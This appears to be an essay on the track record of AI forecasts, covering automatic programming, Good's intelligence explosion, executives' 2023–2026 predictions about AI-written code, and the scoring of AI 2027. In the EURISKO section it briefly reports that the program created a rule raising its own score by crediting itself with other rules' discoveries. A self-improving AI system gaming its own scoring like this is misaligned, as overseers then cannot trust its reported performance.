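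IBM delivered FORTRAN in 1957. As the 1954 claim predicted, compilers took over the translation, and hardly anyone writes machine instructions by hand today. Contrary to the claim, programmers still had to debug, because a compiler translates mistaken formulas as well as correct ones, and easier coding encouraged people to write longer programs. IBM's *Fortran Programmers Primer* promised more modestly to relieve programmers of a lot of "clerical" work.

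Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In his essay collection *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that programmers were more likely to become extinct than powerful, because computers would learn to program themselves. He expected this to come from programs that solve problems with rules of thumb, as he believed people do.

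Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, read many such predictions in their original context. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), he argues that Simon's sentence is less extreme than it looks, since Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as rough manual work and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines do it better, so the context does not weaken Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do. By 1980, machines could do only a small part of human work, and there were far more programmers than in 1960.

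In the early 1980s, hopes shifted to program generators, which asked users what they wanted and wrote the program for them. A British company named its 1981 generator The Last One because it was supposed to be the last program anyone would need to write. James Martin, a computing consultant, argued in *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982) that the number of computers was growing much faster than the number of programmers, so users would have to create many applications themselves. Users did so, mostly with spreadsheets and database tools, but companies still needed programmers for more complicated software and hired more of them.

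Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The engineers planned to use many processors to deduce answers from facts and rules, and to develop software that would write programs from descriptions of what the programs should do. When the main project ended in 1992, it had produced working parallel computers but nothing close to the intelligent machines it had promised. Ordinary computers had become so fast that the project's special hardware offered little advantage.

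### Why programmers were still needed

David Parnas, a software engineer, wrote the essays in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) when he resigned from a panel on American missile defence. He argued that "automatic programming" had always meant programming in a higher-level language than those already available. The programmer usually still had to specify how to solve the problem, and people went on calling that work programming.

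In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, predicted that no single technique would bring a tenfold improvement in programming productivity within a decade, and none did. He distinguished between working out exactly what a program should do and expressing the result in code. Tools had mainly made coding easier. Even a tool that made coding effortless would raise productivity tenfold only if coding had taken up at least nine-tenths of the work.

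Parnas's argument applies only partly to systems that take a goal in plain language. Someone who asks a coding agent to find out why a program is slow and fix it has not specified a method. Brooks had noted a few such exceptions, such as generators for sorting programs, where a few numbers described the problem and experts knew which method suited each case. Coding agents now let people describe the problem without specifying a method for a large part of software.

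Brooks's argument holds up better. Suppose a doctor asks an agent to build a booking system for her clinic. She doesn't specify whether two patients can share an appointment, who can see the records, or what happens when a doctor is ill. The agent can copy what most clinics do, but somebody has to notice where hers differs.

However, the argument does not require that somebody to be a person. Programmers moved to higher-level work because compilers and generators could not do it. If an AI could question the doctor and work out what her clinic needed, she would only have to decide what she wanted. In AI research, much of the remaining work is choosing the question, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 were still poor at deciding what would count as an answer.

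In a 1960 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider expected a period in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He guessed it would last 15 years, but added that it might be 10 or 500.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, wrote the classic argument for self-improving machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasons as follows:

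1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make.

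The weak point is the fourth step, because each machine can improve on the last without causing an explosion. If the first redesign makes a machine 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, all the redesigns together make it only about 21% better. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too quickly, and nothing in the argument guarantees this. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later treated as an open question how much more intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Davidson and Houlden's *r* measures this for AI software.

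However, the first step requires a broader range of abilities than necessary, because a machine that was good only at designing AI could start the process. This is why current forecasts focus on a superhuman AI researcher.

Good expected the step from human ability to ultraintelligence to be short, because he assumed that it would only double the cost of the machine. Muehlhauser collected his dates:

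| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | An explosive development in science, led by machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

All of these dates have passed. Good was much more accurate about the technology than about the timing. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks.

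### A program that changed its own rules

In the 1970s, the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built AM (Automated Mathematician), a program that tested part of Good's idea. It began with about 100 basic mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for changing them and deciding which results were interesting. It rediscovered numbers, prime numbers and the conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. It could not prove anything, and after a while it stopped finding much of interest. Its rules worked well for sets but poorly for numbers, and it could not write new rules.

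Lenat therefore gave his next program, EURISKO, the ability to change its own rules and keep the ones that worked. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of a space-battle game. After simulating many battles, EURISKO chose a large number of slow, heavily armoured ships, and Lenat won. He won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, because he had checked its results and steered it between runs.

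EURISKO also produced a rule that raised its own score by listing itself as a creator of valuable discoveries made by other rules. Lenat had to protect part of the program from such changes.

In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown explained that AM owed much of its success to Lisp, the language it was written in. A small change to a short mathematical definition in Lisp often produced another meaningful definition, but a small change to a rule of thumb usually produced nonsense unless a person first found a better way to write the rules down. EURISKO could improve itself, but not enough to keep going without Lenat. He decided that such programs needed far more general knowledge, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge by hand.

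### From Solomonoff to seed AI

Ray Solomonoff, another founder of AI, put the feedback into numbers in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). Suppose that a community of human-level AI researchers takes four years to double its own speed. At twice the speed it needs two years for the next doubling, then one, and so on:

4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 years

Solomonoff called the end of this series the "infinity point", though he expected growth to hit physical limits before then. The calculation also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. In Davidson and Houlden's terms, this makes *r* infinite.

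Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the best-known forecast of this kind in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on the growth of computing power. His forecast covered enhanced human brains as well as AI. Superhuman intelligence had not arrived when the 30 years ended in 2023, but his later date of 2030 has not yet passed.

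Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, made a similar calculation in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). He started with a two-year doubling, so the series ends after only four years. He estimated from trends in computing speed that computers would match the brain's raw processing power in 2021.

Around 2000 he began to write about "seed AI", a program designed to understand and rewrite its own code. It would have to be good enough at improving itself, but would not have to match people at everything. Today's models mainly help people build the next model instead of redesigning themselves, so the feedback depends much more on chips and human researchers than it was supposed to with seed AI.

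### The general record

Several studies have looked beyond famous predictions, which are not a fair sample. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'.

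That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column Armstrong and Sotala had used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at their predicted date. Good and Kurzweil were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' fields. Among researchers working on general AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers.

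AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and some other entries from MIRI's dataset of AI predictions, leaving 65. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that all six predictions made before 1980 gave a wait for human-level AI shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waits. People who volunteered a date in public tended to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people did in surveys.

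Respondents to the one early survey were much more cautious than Simon or Good. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the answers for human-level AI: 17 respondents chose 20 years or less, 20 chose 50 years, and 26 chose more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three-quarters of these answers had not yet been proved wrong. If no machine had adult human intelligence by 2022, when the 50 years ended, 37 of the 63 answers were too early.

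### How much the early misses matter

If AI is first able to do all of AI research in 2035, everyone who predicted an earlier date will have been wrong, just as they would be if it never happened. A long series of failed predictions is therefore weak evidence about whether it will happen in 2035 or never. It is better evidence that confident experts can be wrong by decades, which is a good reason to give little weight to a date based only on an expert's intuition.

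Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate based only on the past failures. If something has not happened in *n* years, the rule puts the chance that it happens next year at 1/(*n* + 2). With 70 years since AI was founded as a field in 1956, the chance for 2027 is 1/72, or about 1.4%. But the rule ignores progress since years like 1977, when no machine could do an hour of a programmer's work from a plain-language request. Anyone who accepts the evidence of that progress should give a much higher figure.

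Forecast dates have also stopped moving later. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, judged from a chart that the median date had been moving later by about a year every year. But respondents to AI Impacts' surveys thought high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* found that coding and text generation had advanced faster than the experts predicted, while robotics and game playing had advanced more slowly.

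Simon and Good had a few impressive programs but no good way to measure how far those programs were from human ability. Today's forecasters can at least measure progress on many tasks and check whether a trend continues. EURISKO is a more worrying precedent. It did very well in a game where it could test thousands of designs by simulation, but stalled when it needed a new way to represent concepts. Today's agents also do best when a program can score their work, so anyone who forecasts fully automated research in 2027 has to assume that agents will soon do well without a score.

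## Predictions about AI-written code, 2023 to 2026

Herbert Simon expected programming to disappear as an occupation, and it was decades before people could tell he was wrong. Since 2023, the heads of AI companies have made similar predictions with much shorter deadlines, several of which have already passed.

The best-known prediction is Dario Amodei's, from 10 March 2025. In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and judge whether its design was secure, though he expected AI to take over these tasks eventually. Amodei left it vague whose code he meant, but Fortune (2025) reported the 90% as a share of "all the code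 produced", which made it a claim about code worldwide.

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its rivals would probably have an AI engineer that year (quoted in Fortune). He added that it would be very expensive to run at first, according to the automatic transcript in Speak AI's *#2255*. That spring, in Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, he predicted that AI would write most of the code for research on Llama, Meta's family of models.

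The table gives the verdicts as of the end of November 2026. Words in quotation marks are the speaker's own, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Measure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emad Mostaque, Stability AI, 2023 | "There will be no programmers in five years" | 2028 | Jobs | Not yet due, but very unlikely |
| Matt Garman, Amazon Web Services, 2024 | "it's possible that most developers are not coding" | 2026, "or some amount of time" | Developers' work | Too hedged to fail |
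| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI as "a sort of mid-level engineer" | End of 2025 | Capability | About a year late |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, February 2025 | An OpenAI model might become the best competitive programmer | End of 2025 | Contest results | Roughly on time |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Share of code | Late at Anthropic, wrong for the industry |
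| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Share of code | Missed |
| Zuckerberg, spring 2025 | AI writes "most of the code" for Llama research, not counting autocomplete | Autumn 2026 | Share of one project's code | Plausible, but Meta has published no figure |
| Kevin Scott, Microsoft, spring 2025 | AI generates 95% of code | 2030 | Share of code | Not yet due |
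| Jeff Dean, Google, May 2025 | AI working around the clock at the level of a junior engineer | About May 2026 | Capability | Plausible, but there is no agreed test |

The Decoder reported Mostaque's prediction in *In five years, there will be no programmers left*, Windows Central reported Garman's, and Jacobs reported Scott's in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and says it met that goal.

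Altman's prediction is the easiest to score because programming contests have fixed problems and a ranking. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11.

Nobody defined a test for Zuckerberg's prediction of an AI engineer. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, which is also set at the level of a mid-career engineer. A released model first reached that threshold in November 2026, almost 11 months after Zuckerberg's deadline.

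For Mostaque's prediction to come true, every software developer job in the world would have to disappear by 2028. But ETN's *Microsoftin data*, a Finnish article on a Microsoft report, says that the number of software developers in the United States grew by 8.5% in 2025, to about 2.2 million.

### What counts as AI-written code

Google has published the clearest series of figures. AI generated 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that developers review this code. The figures therefore do not show how much work people put into instructing the AI or correcting its code.

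Google's other figures show how much the definition matters. In June 2024 its engineers reported that AI completions accounted for half of code characters, dividing the characters people accepted from AI by the total they accepted or typed. The company gave its 25% figure four months later. AI's role had presumably not halved by then, so the two figures must measure different things. By Google DeepMind's count, engineers handed only 7.5% of code changes entirely to an agent in April 2026, the month of the 75% figure.

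Anthropic measures Claude's share of merged code, which is code that has passed review and become part of a project. That share rose from low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. At about the same time, the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, put Claude's share at "90%-plus", according to Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*. Both figures can be true, but Rao was speaking on a podcast and didn't define his.

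Amodei said in early 2026 that his prediction had come true on time at Anthropic and some of its customers, with AI writing 90% of the code, though he called lines of code a very weak measure. His claim is hard to believe for Anthropic as a whole, because the company reported "over 80%" for May, and it would probably have reported more if it had passed 90% the previous September. Some teams may well have reached 90% by September.

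For the wider industry, the best data come from GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. Programmers propose a change by opening a "pull request", which others review before merging. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. GitHub calls this a minimum because it cannot detect every agent. The figure also counts a one-line change the same as a thousand-line one, so the share of code written by agents could be higher or lower.

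Other counts are lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), an independent tracker, found signs of an agent in 32.5% of the public pull requests it sampled up to late September. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) looked at a million important open-source projects, where the share that agents co-authored rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. The figures also vary by programming language. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), GitHub detected AI in about 40–44% of merged pull requests in TypeScript, Python and Rust, but in 21–34% of those in Java, C# and C++.

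EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Sonar in which 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025. Under this definition, a developer who wrote a function herself and then asked AI to tidy it up might count the whole function.

Headlines can distort such figures further. TechRadar's *AI coding tools are now the default* reported that AI generates nearly two-thirds of code, when the finding was that 64% of companies generate most of their code with AI assistance. Assuming companies of equal size, the overall share could be anywhere from about a third, if those companies use AI for just over half their code and the others never use it, to 82%, if those companies use it for all their code and the others for half.

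The next table applies Amodei's 90% to each reading.

| Reading of "90% of the code" | Nearest available figure | Did AI reach 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Characters from accepted completions, Google | 50% in June 2024 | Unknown |
| New code that AI generates and people review, Google | 50% in autumn 2025, 75% in April 2026 | No |
| Merged code, Anthropic | Over 80% in May 2026 | Very unlikely |
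| Code that AI generated or significantly assisted, Sonar's respondents | 42% in 2025 | No |
| Pull requests that an agent drafted, GitHub | Over 40% in September 2026 | No |
| Changes handed entirely to an agent, Google | 11.9% in September 2026 | No |

The prediction comes closest to being true for merged code at Amodei's company, though AI probably took at least a year there to reach the share he expected within six months. For code everywhere, the prediction had not come true more than a year after the deadline.

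Zuckerberg's prediction about Llama research at least specified the project and excluded autocomplete, but nobody outside Meta can check it. Jacobs reports that some Meta teams had a goal for early 2026 of 65% of engineers using AI to write more than 75% of the code they committed. A team could meet that goal with AI writing only about half its code (0.65 × 0.75 = 0.49), if the other engineers used no AI and everyone committed the same amount.

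### Writing more code and getting more done

AI's share of code can rise without people writing less. GitHub's figures imply that agents opened about 18 million pull requests in March 2026 and that about 90 million others showed no sign of an agent. In September, agents opened 110 million, and the others had grown to as many as 165 million, though some of those probably came from agents that GitHub did not detect. But much of the increase in AI's share came from additional code, which may or may not be useful.

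In July 2025, METR published a randomized trial that tested whether AI saves developers time. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, usually the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

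The slowdown finding is out of date because the developers were using early-2025 tools. They also knew the code thoroughly, which left the tools less to contribute. Their mistake about their own speed is more relevant today, because many of the larger estimates of AI's benefits still rely on users' own estimates.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and more developers, and it reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster. Both results were too imprecise to rule out that AI had no effect.

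METR did not trust these figures, because AI had become too popular for the experiment to work. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them but make no difference to the rest. If she submits only the five that AI would not speed up, the trial will show no benefit, although AI would save her a quarter of her total time. METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low and began redesigning the study.

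Even a large saving in coding time need not produce much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but had raised releases, the versions that developers consider ready for users, by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. One of the three had reported with colleagues in July that code output was growing far faster than releases. If the 180% and the 30% applied to the same project, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

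GitHub's totals show a smaller gap of the same kind. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September programmers and their agents made more than five times as many commits (saved changes) as a year earlier, but merged nearly four times as many pull requests.

According to @IT, people merged 90% of pull requests that involved AI agents within two weeks in September, compared with about 86% of the others. In February, the rate for pull requests involving agents had been slightly lower than for the others. The change could be due to better code or less strict reviewers. But if developers accept most of the extra code and releases hardly increase, the limit must come after the code is written, for example in testing or in deciding what users need.

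Zuckerberg described such a limit in the interview where he predicted that AI would write most of the Llama code. Meta had tried to automate experiments on its ad-ranking system, but its staff already had more good ideas than they could test, because each test needed computing power and hundreds of thousands of users. Ideas from AI would therefore not help until they were better than the ones people were already testing. Zuckerberg expected that to happen fairly soon, but it is a much harder standard to meet than writing most of the code.

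### Which predictions held up

The predictions were most accurate for tasks where a program could check the AI's output. Altman's came true roughly on time because a contest problem is fully specified from the start and requires only a correct program. Amodei's 90% prediction came true late, and mostly only in the literal sense. Within a year or so of his deadline, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic, the company he knew best, but people still spent time on the design decisions he had mentioned.

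Predictions that AI would replace engineers have been less accurate. Even on a generous reading of "mid-level engineer," Zuckerberg's was a year late, and for Mostaque's to come true, a growing profession would have to disappear in less than two years. Both men inferred from the code AI could write that it would be able to do an engineer's job, but the evidence on releases suggests that the gap between writing code and doing the job is larger than they assumed.

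Executives were right about the direction, but like METR's outside experts at the time, they overestimated the immediate benefits. Amodei's error of a year is small compared with those of Simon and Good, but it is longer than the six months he allowed at most. Scott gave his prediction five years, and at Google's recent pace AI could generate 95% of new code there well before 2030. Whether Google would then need fewer engineers depends on how much of their work is in the other 5% and in the tasks before and after coding.

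## How AI 2027 and other detailed forecasts have scored

*AI 2027* gave dates and figures for revenue, computing power, benchmark scores and much else, so graders can check whether each prediction came true and also estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. They can't estimate that pace from a single prediction that either comes true or doesn't, such as an executive's that AI will write 90% of code by a certain month.

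### Turning a scenario into a grade

For each measure, the grader finds when the scenario reached the value that the real world has now reached, and compares the two waiting times:

pace = time the scenario took / time reality took

Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, about 2.4 months later if that means mid-June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so its value grew at about 40% of the scenario's pace (2.4 / 6).

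AI 2027's grade on METR's 80% time horizon depends on which trajectory counts as the prediction. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that actual progress was 104% as fast as in a typical simulation from their April 2025 model that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027. It was only 66% as fast as in the faulty graph that the group had publicised.

The score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded concerned computing power. If those seven were exactly on pace and the other eight, spread over four more categories, were at half pace, the average would be 73% over predictions but 60% over categories. In the actual results, averages over categories gave 58–66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures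 because they are less sure what a given amount of compute can achieve than how much compute there will be. That is a sensible reason, but other graders could defend a figure almost 20 points higher.

### The grades for 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. If that pace continued, the takeoff that the scenario spreads across 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

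The largest benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. Compute was mostly on pace, although the group thought no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

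AI's contribution to software research scored worst, at 17% of the predicted pace. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, the forecasters explained that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2x to 1.4x in a year, and the forecasters later decided that the true figures were 1.05x and 1.23x. Uplift would have grown almost as much as predicted, but it would have ended only slightly above the scenario's starting point of 1.2x.

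Most of AI 2027's descriptions of 2025 were accurate. AI agents that shop or book travel struggled to find regular users, while coding agents spread quickly. The forecasters had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they judged the real lead to be two months at most. They were unsure how to score an episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", because the scenario had said such extreme incidents would stop unless users provoked them.

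*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from that autumn, was more favorable. It found that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September, which implies a pace of roughly 80%. That is too generous, because the best SWE-bench score was still only 81% at the end of the year.

The group's own estimate rose to about 75% in July 2026 and 70–90% in August. Part of the August rise may come from the group no longer grading the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss. The group thought the scenario's early-2026 chapter on coding automation was very accurate and the mid-2026 chapter on China much less so. As far as the group knew, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects into one. But the predicted six-month gap between Chinese and American models was close to the four months that the Epoch Capabilities Index suggested.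 The biggest numerical miss was public attention, which did not increase in the survey chosen to measure it.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as a scenario at the 80th percentile of speed. Reality should be slower than such a scenario four times out of five, so a pace below 100% does not mean that the team was overconfident.

### Five months ahead

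In November, Lifland and colleagues reported that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reached five months later. The figure comes from METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, with 80% of the increase attributed to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Using the 80% share as an exponent instead gives nearly the same result (1.9^0.8 ≈ 1.67).

In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. By the formula in the underlying model, that makes overall progress (1.9 + 1) / 2 = 1.45 times as fast. A factor of 1.7 in October is clearly ahead of that.

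But METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration of only 1.3. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would then be 1.24, which corresponds to software research going about 1.5 times as fast. The scenario's company reached that speed in early 2026, so reality would be more than half a year behind the scenario. METR's central estimate supports the claim of a five-month lead, but its range does not rule out a lag.

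Even if the 1.7 is right, it measures the current speed of progress, whereas a benchmark score or a company's revenue reflects all the progress so far. A company's AI can therefore be less capable than the scenario predicted but improving faster. METR also had data on unreleased models, which the group lacked when it graded uplift in February and August, so some of the low uplift grades may have come from underestimating what AI was already contributing. However, the slow growth Naam found in OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work still counts against the scenario.

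The group's August forecasts did much worse on this measure than the scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's central estimate is too high. Before anyone had made a second measurement, the group concluded that its model was wrong.

Ryan Greenblatt forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to thezvi. If AI's contribution was 1.7, the added speed was between two and five times what he expected. This comparison is somewhat unfair if he meant an average for the year. But if the factor rose steadily from 1.2 in January to 1.7 in October, it averaged about 1.45 over those months, which is still above his range. His forecast would be right if the low end of METR's estimates is correct.

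In May 2026, Benjamin Todd similarly judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

Kokotajlo had written a year-by-year scenario before. In "What 2026 Looks Like", published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he described each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from the first three years:

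| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The grader spent about an hour scoring the predictions, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, so the grading is only partly independent. Still, getting over half right is impressive for a story in which any detail could have gone differently. One of the hardest predictions was Kokotajlo's estimate that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Every prediction the grader marked as wrong went beyond what experts generally expected.

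Kokotajlo predicted the technology better than its social effects. He expected language models to progress from predicting text to chatting, then to writing notes to themselves while they worked, and then to acting as agents in groups that check each other's work. Collier (2026) asked him about his misses in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split between political camps with separate technology. He had also expected developers to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. He thought new chip factories would ease the shortage in 2024, but most were late.

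Some of his dates were too late. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years before he expected it, and AI learned to play Diplomacy well three years early. He also predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, but told Collier that the real number was already in the billions.

When asked how much this record should count in favor of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered "not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the 2021 essay but many more changes in technology, including the intelligence explosion. His record is a good reason to take his view of the next year or two seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens once AI does the research, because nothing in the 2021 essay tested his judgement on that.

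### Forecasts that fall due in 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the essay's main predictions in mid-2026. It found three on track, two open, two too early to judge and one clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fall behind. An earlier evaluation, *How did Leo do* (Harris, March 2026), relied on Claude for most of its analysis, and the scorecard is also partly AI-written. Both are useful lists of claims, but neither is a strong independent judgement.

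Aschenbrenner's prediction about AI research covers the work of both engineers and researchers, and the two should be graded separately. In November 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its High level, which it had defined by comparison with a mid-career research engineer. This suggests that AI is close to doing an engineer's work. It cannot yet do a researcher's, judging by the rejected papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote. Aschenbrenner's date looks much less extreme now that the AI Futures Project shares it, but both forecasts could be wrong.

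*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptic's competing forecast for the same deadline, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. If METR is right about Anthropic, this forecast may already have failed, depending on whether AI that mostly assists human researchers counts as meaningfully self-improving.

### Which way the errors lean

The next table collects forecasts that events have largely settled. The last row depends on METR's central estimate.

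| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Survey on 2025: 88% on the same benchmark by December | 81% | Too fast |
| Same survey: combined revenue of leading AI companies | About twice the forecast | Too slow |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel: best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | In the predicted range by May | Probably too slow |
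| Greenblatt: AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | About 1.7 by October | Too slow |

The longest time horizon METR has measured entered the panel's predicted range with more than seven months of 2026 left, and that record can drop only if METR revises its measurements. But the official figure may not rise much more by the end of the year, because METR has too few hard tasks to measure longer horizons.

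Predictions of spectacular AI events in 2025 were mostly too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single person that year, and another forecaster's 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Neither happened. However, people who make bold public predictions don't represent forecasters in general, and even well-calibrated 60% forecasts fail 40% of the time.

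Forecasters therefore erred in both directions. They overestimated benchmark results in 2025, but they underestimated revenue throughout and expected too little from AI in 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much because of the benchmark misses. It adds that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, so the misses are stronger evidence against their views. The higher-than-expected revenue is evidence in the other direction and is at least as relevant, since customers pay for work that benchmarks may not measure.

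### Learning or following noise

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025, then earlier in April 2026, slightly earlier in August, and sharply earlier in November. A change of direction doesn't necessarily mean the forecasting was bad, because new evidence can point either way. Forecasters who overreact to chance results tend to reverse themselves repeatedly. Several moves in the same direction more often mean that they reacted too little the first time.

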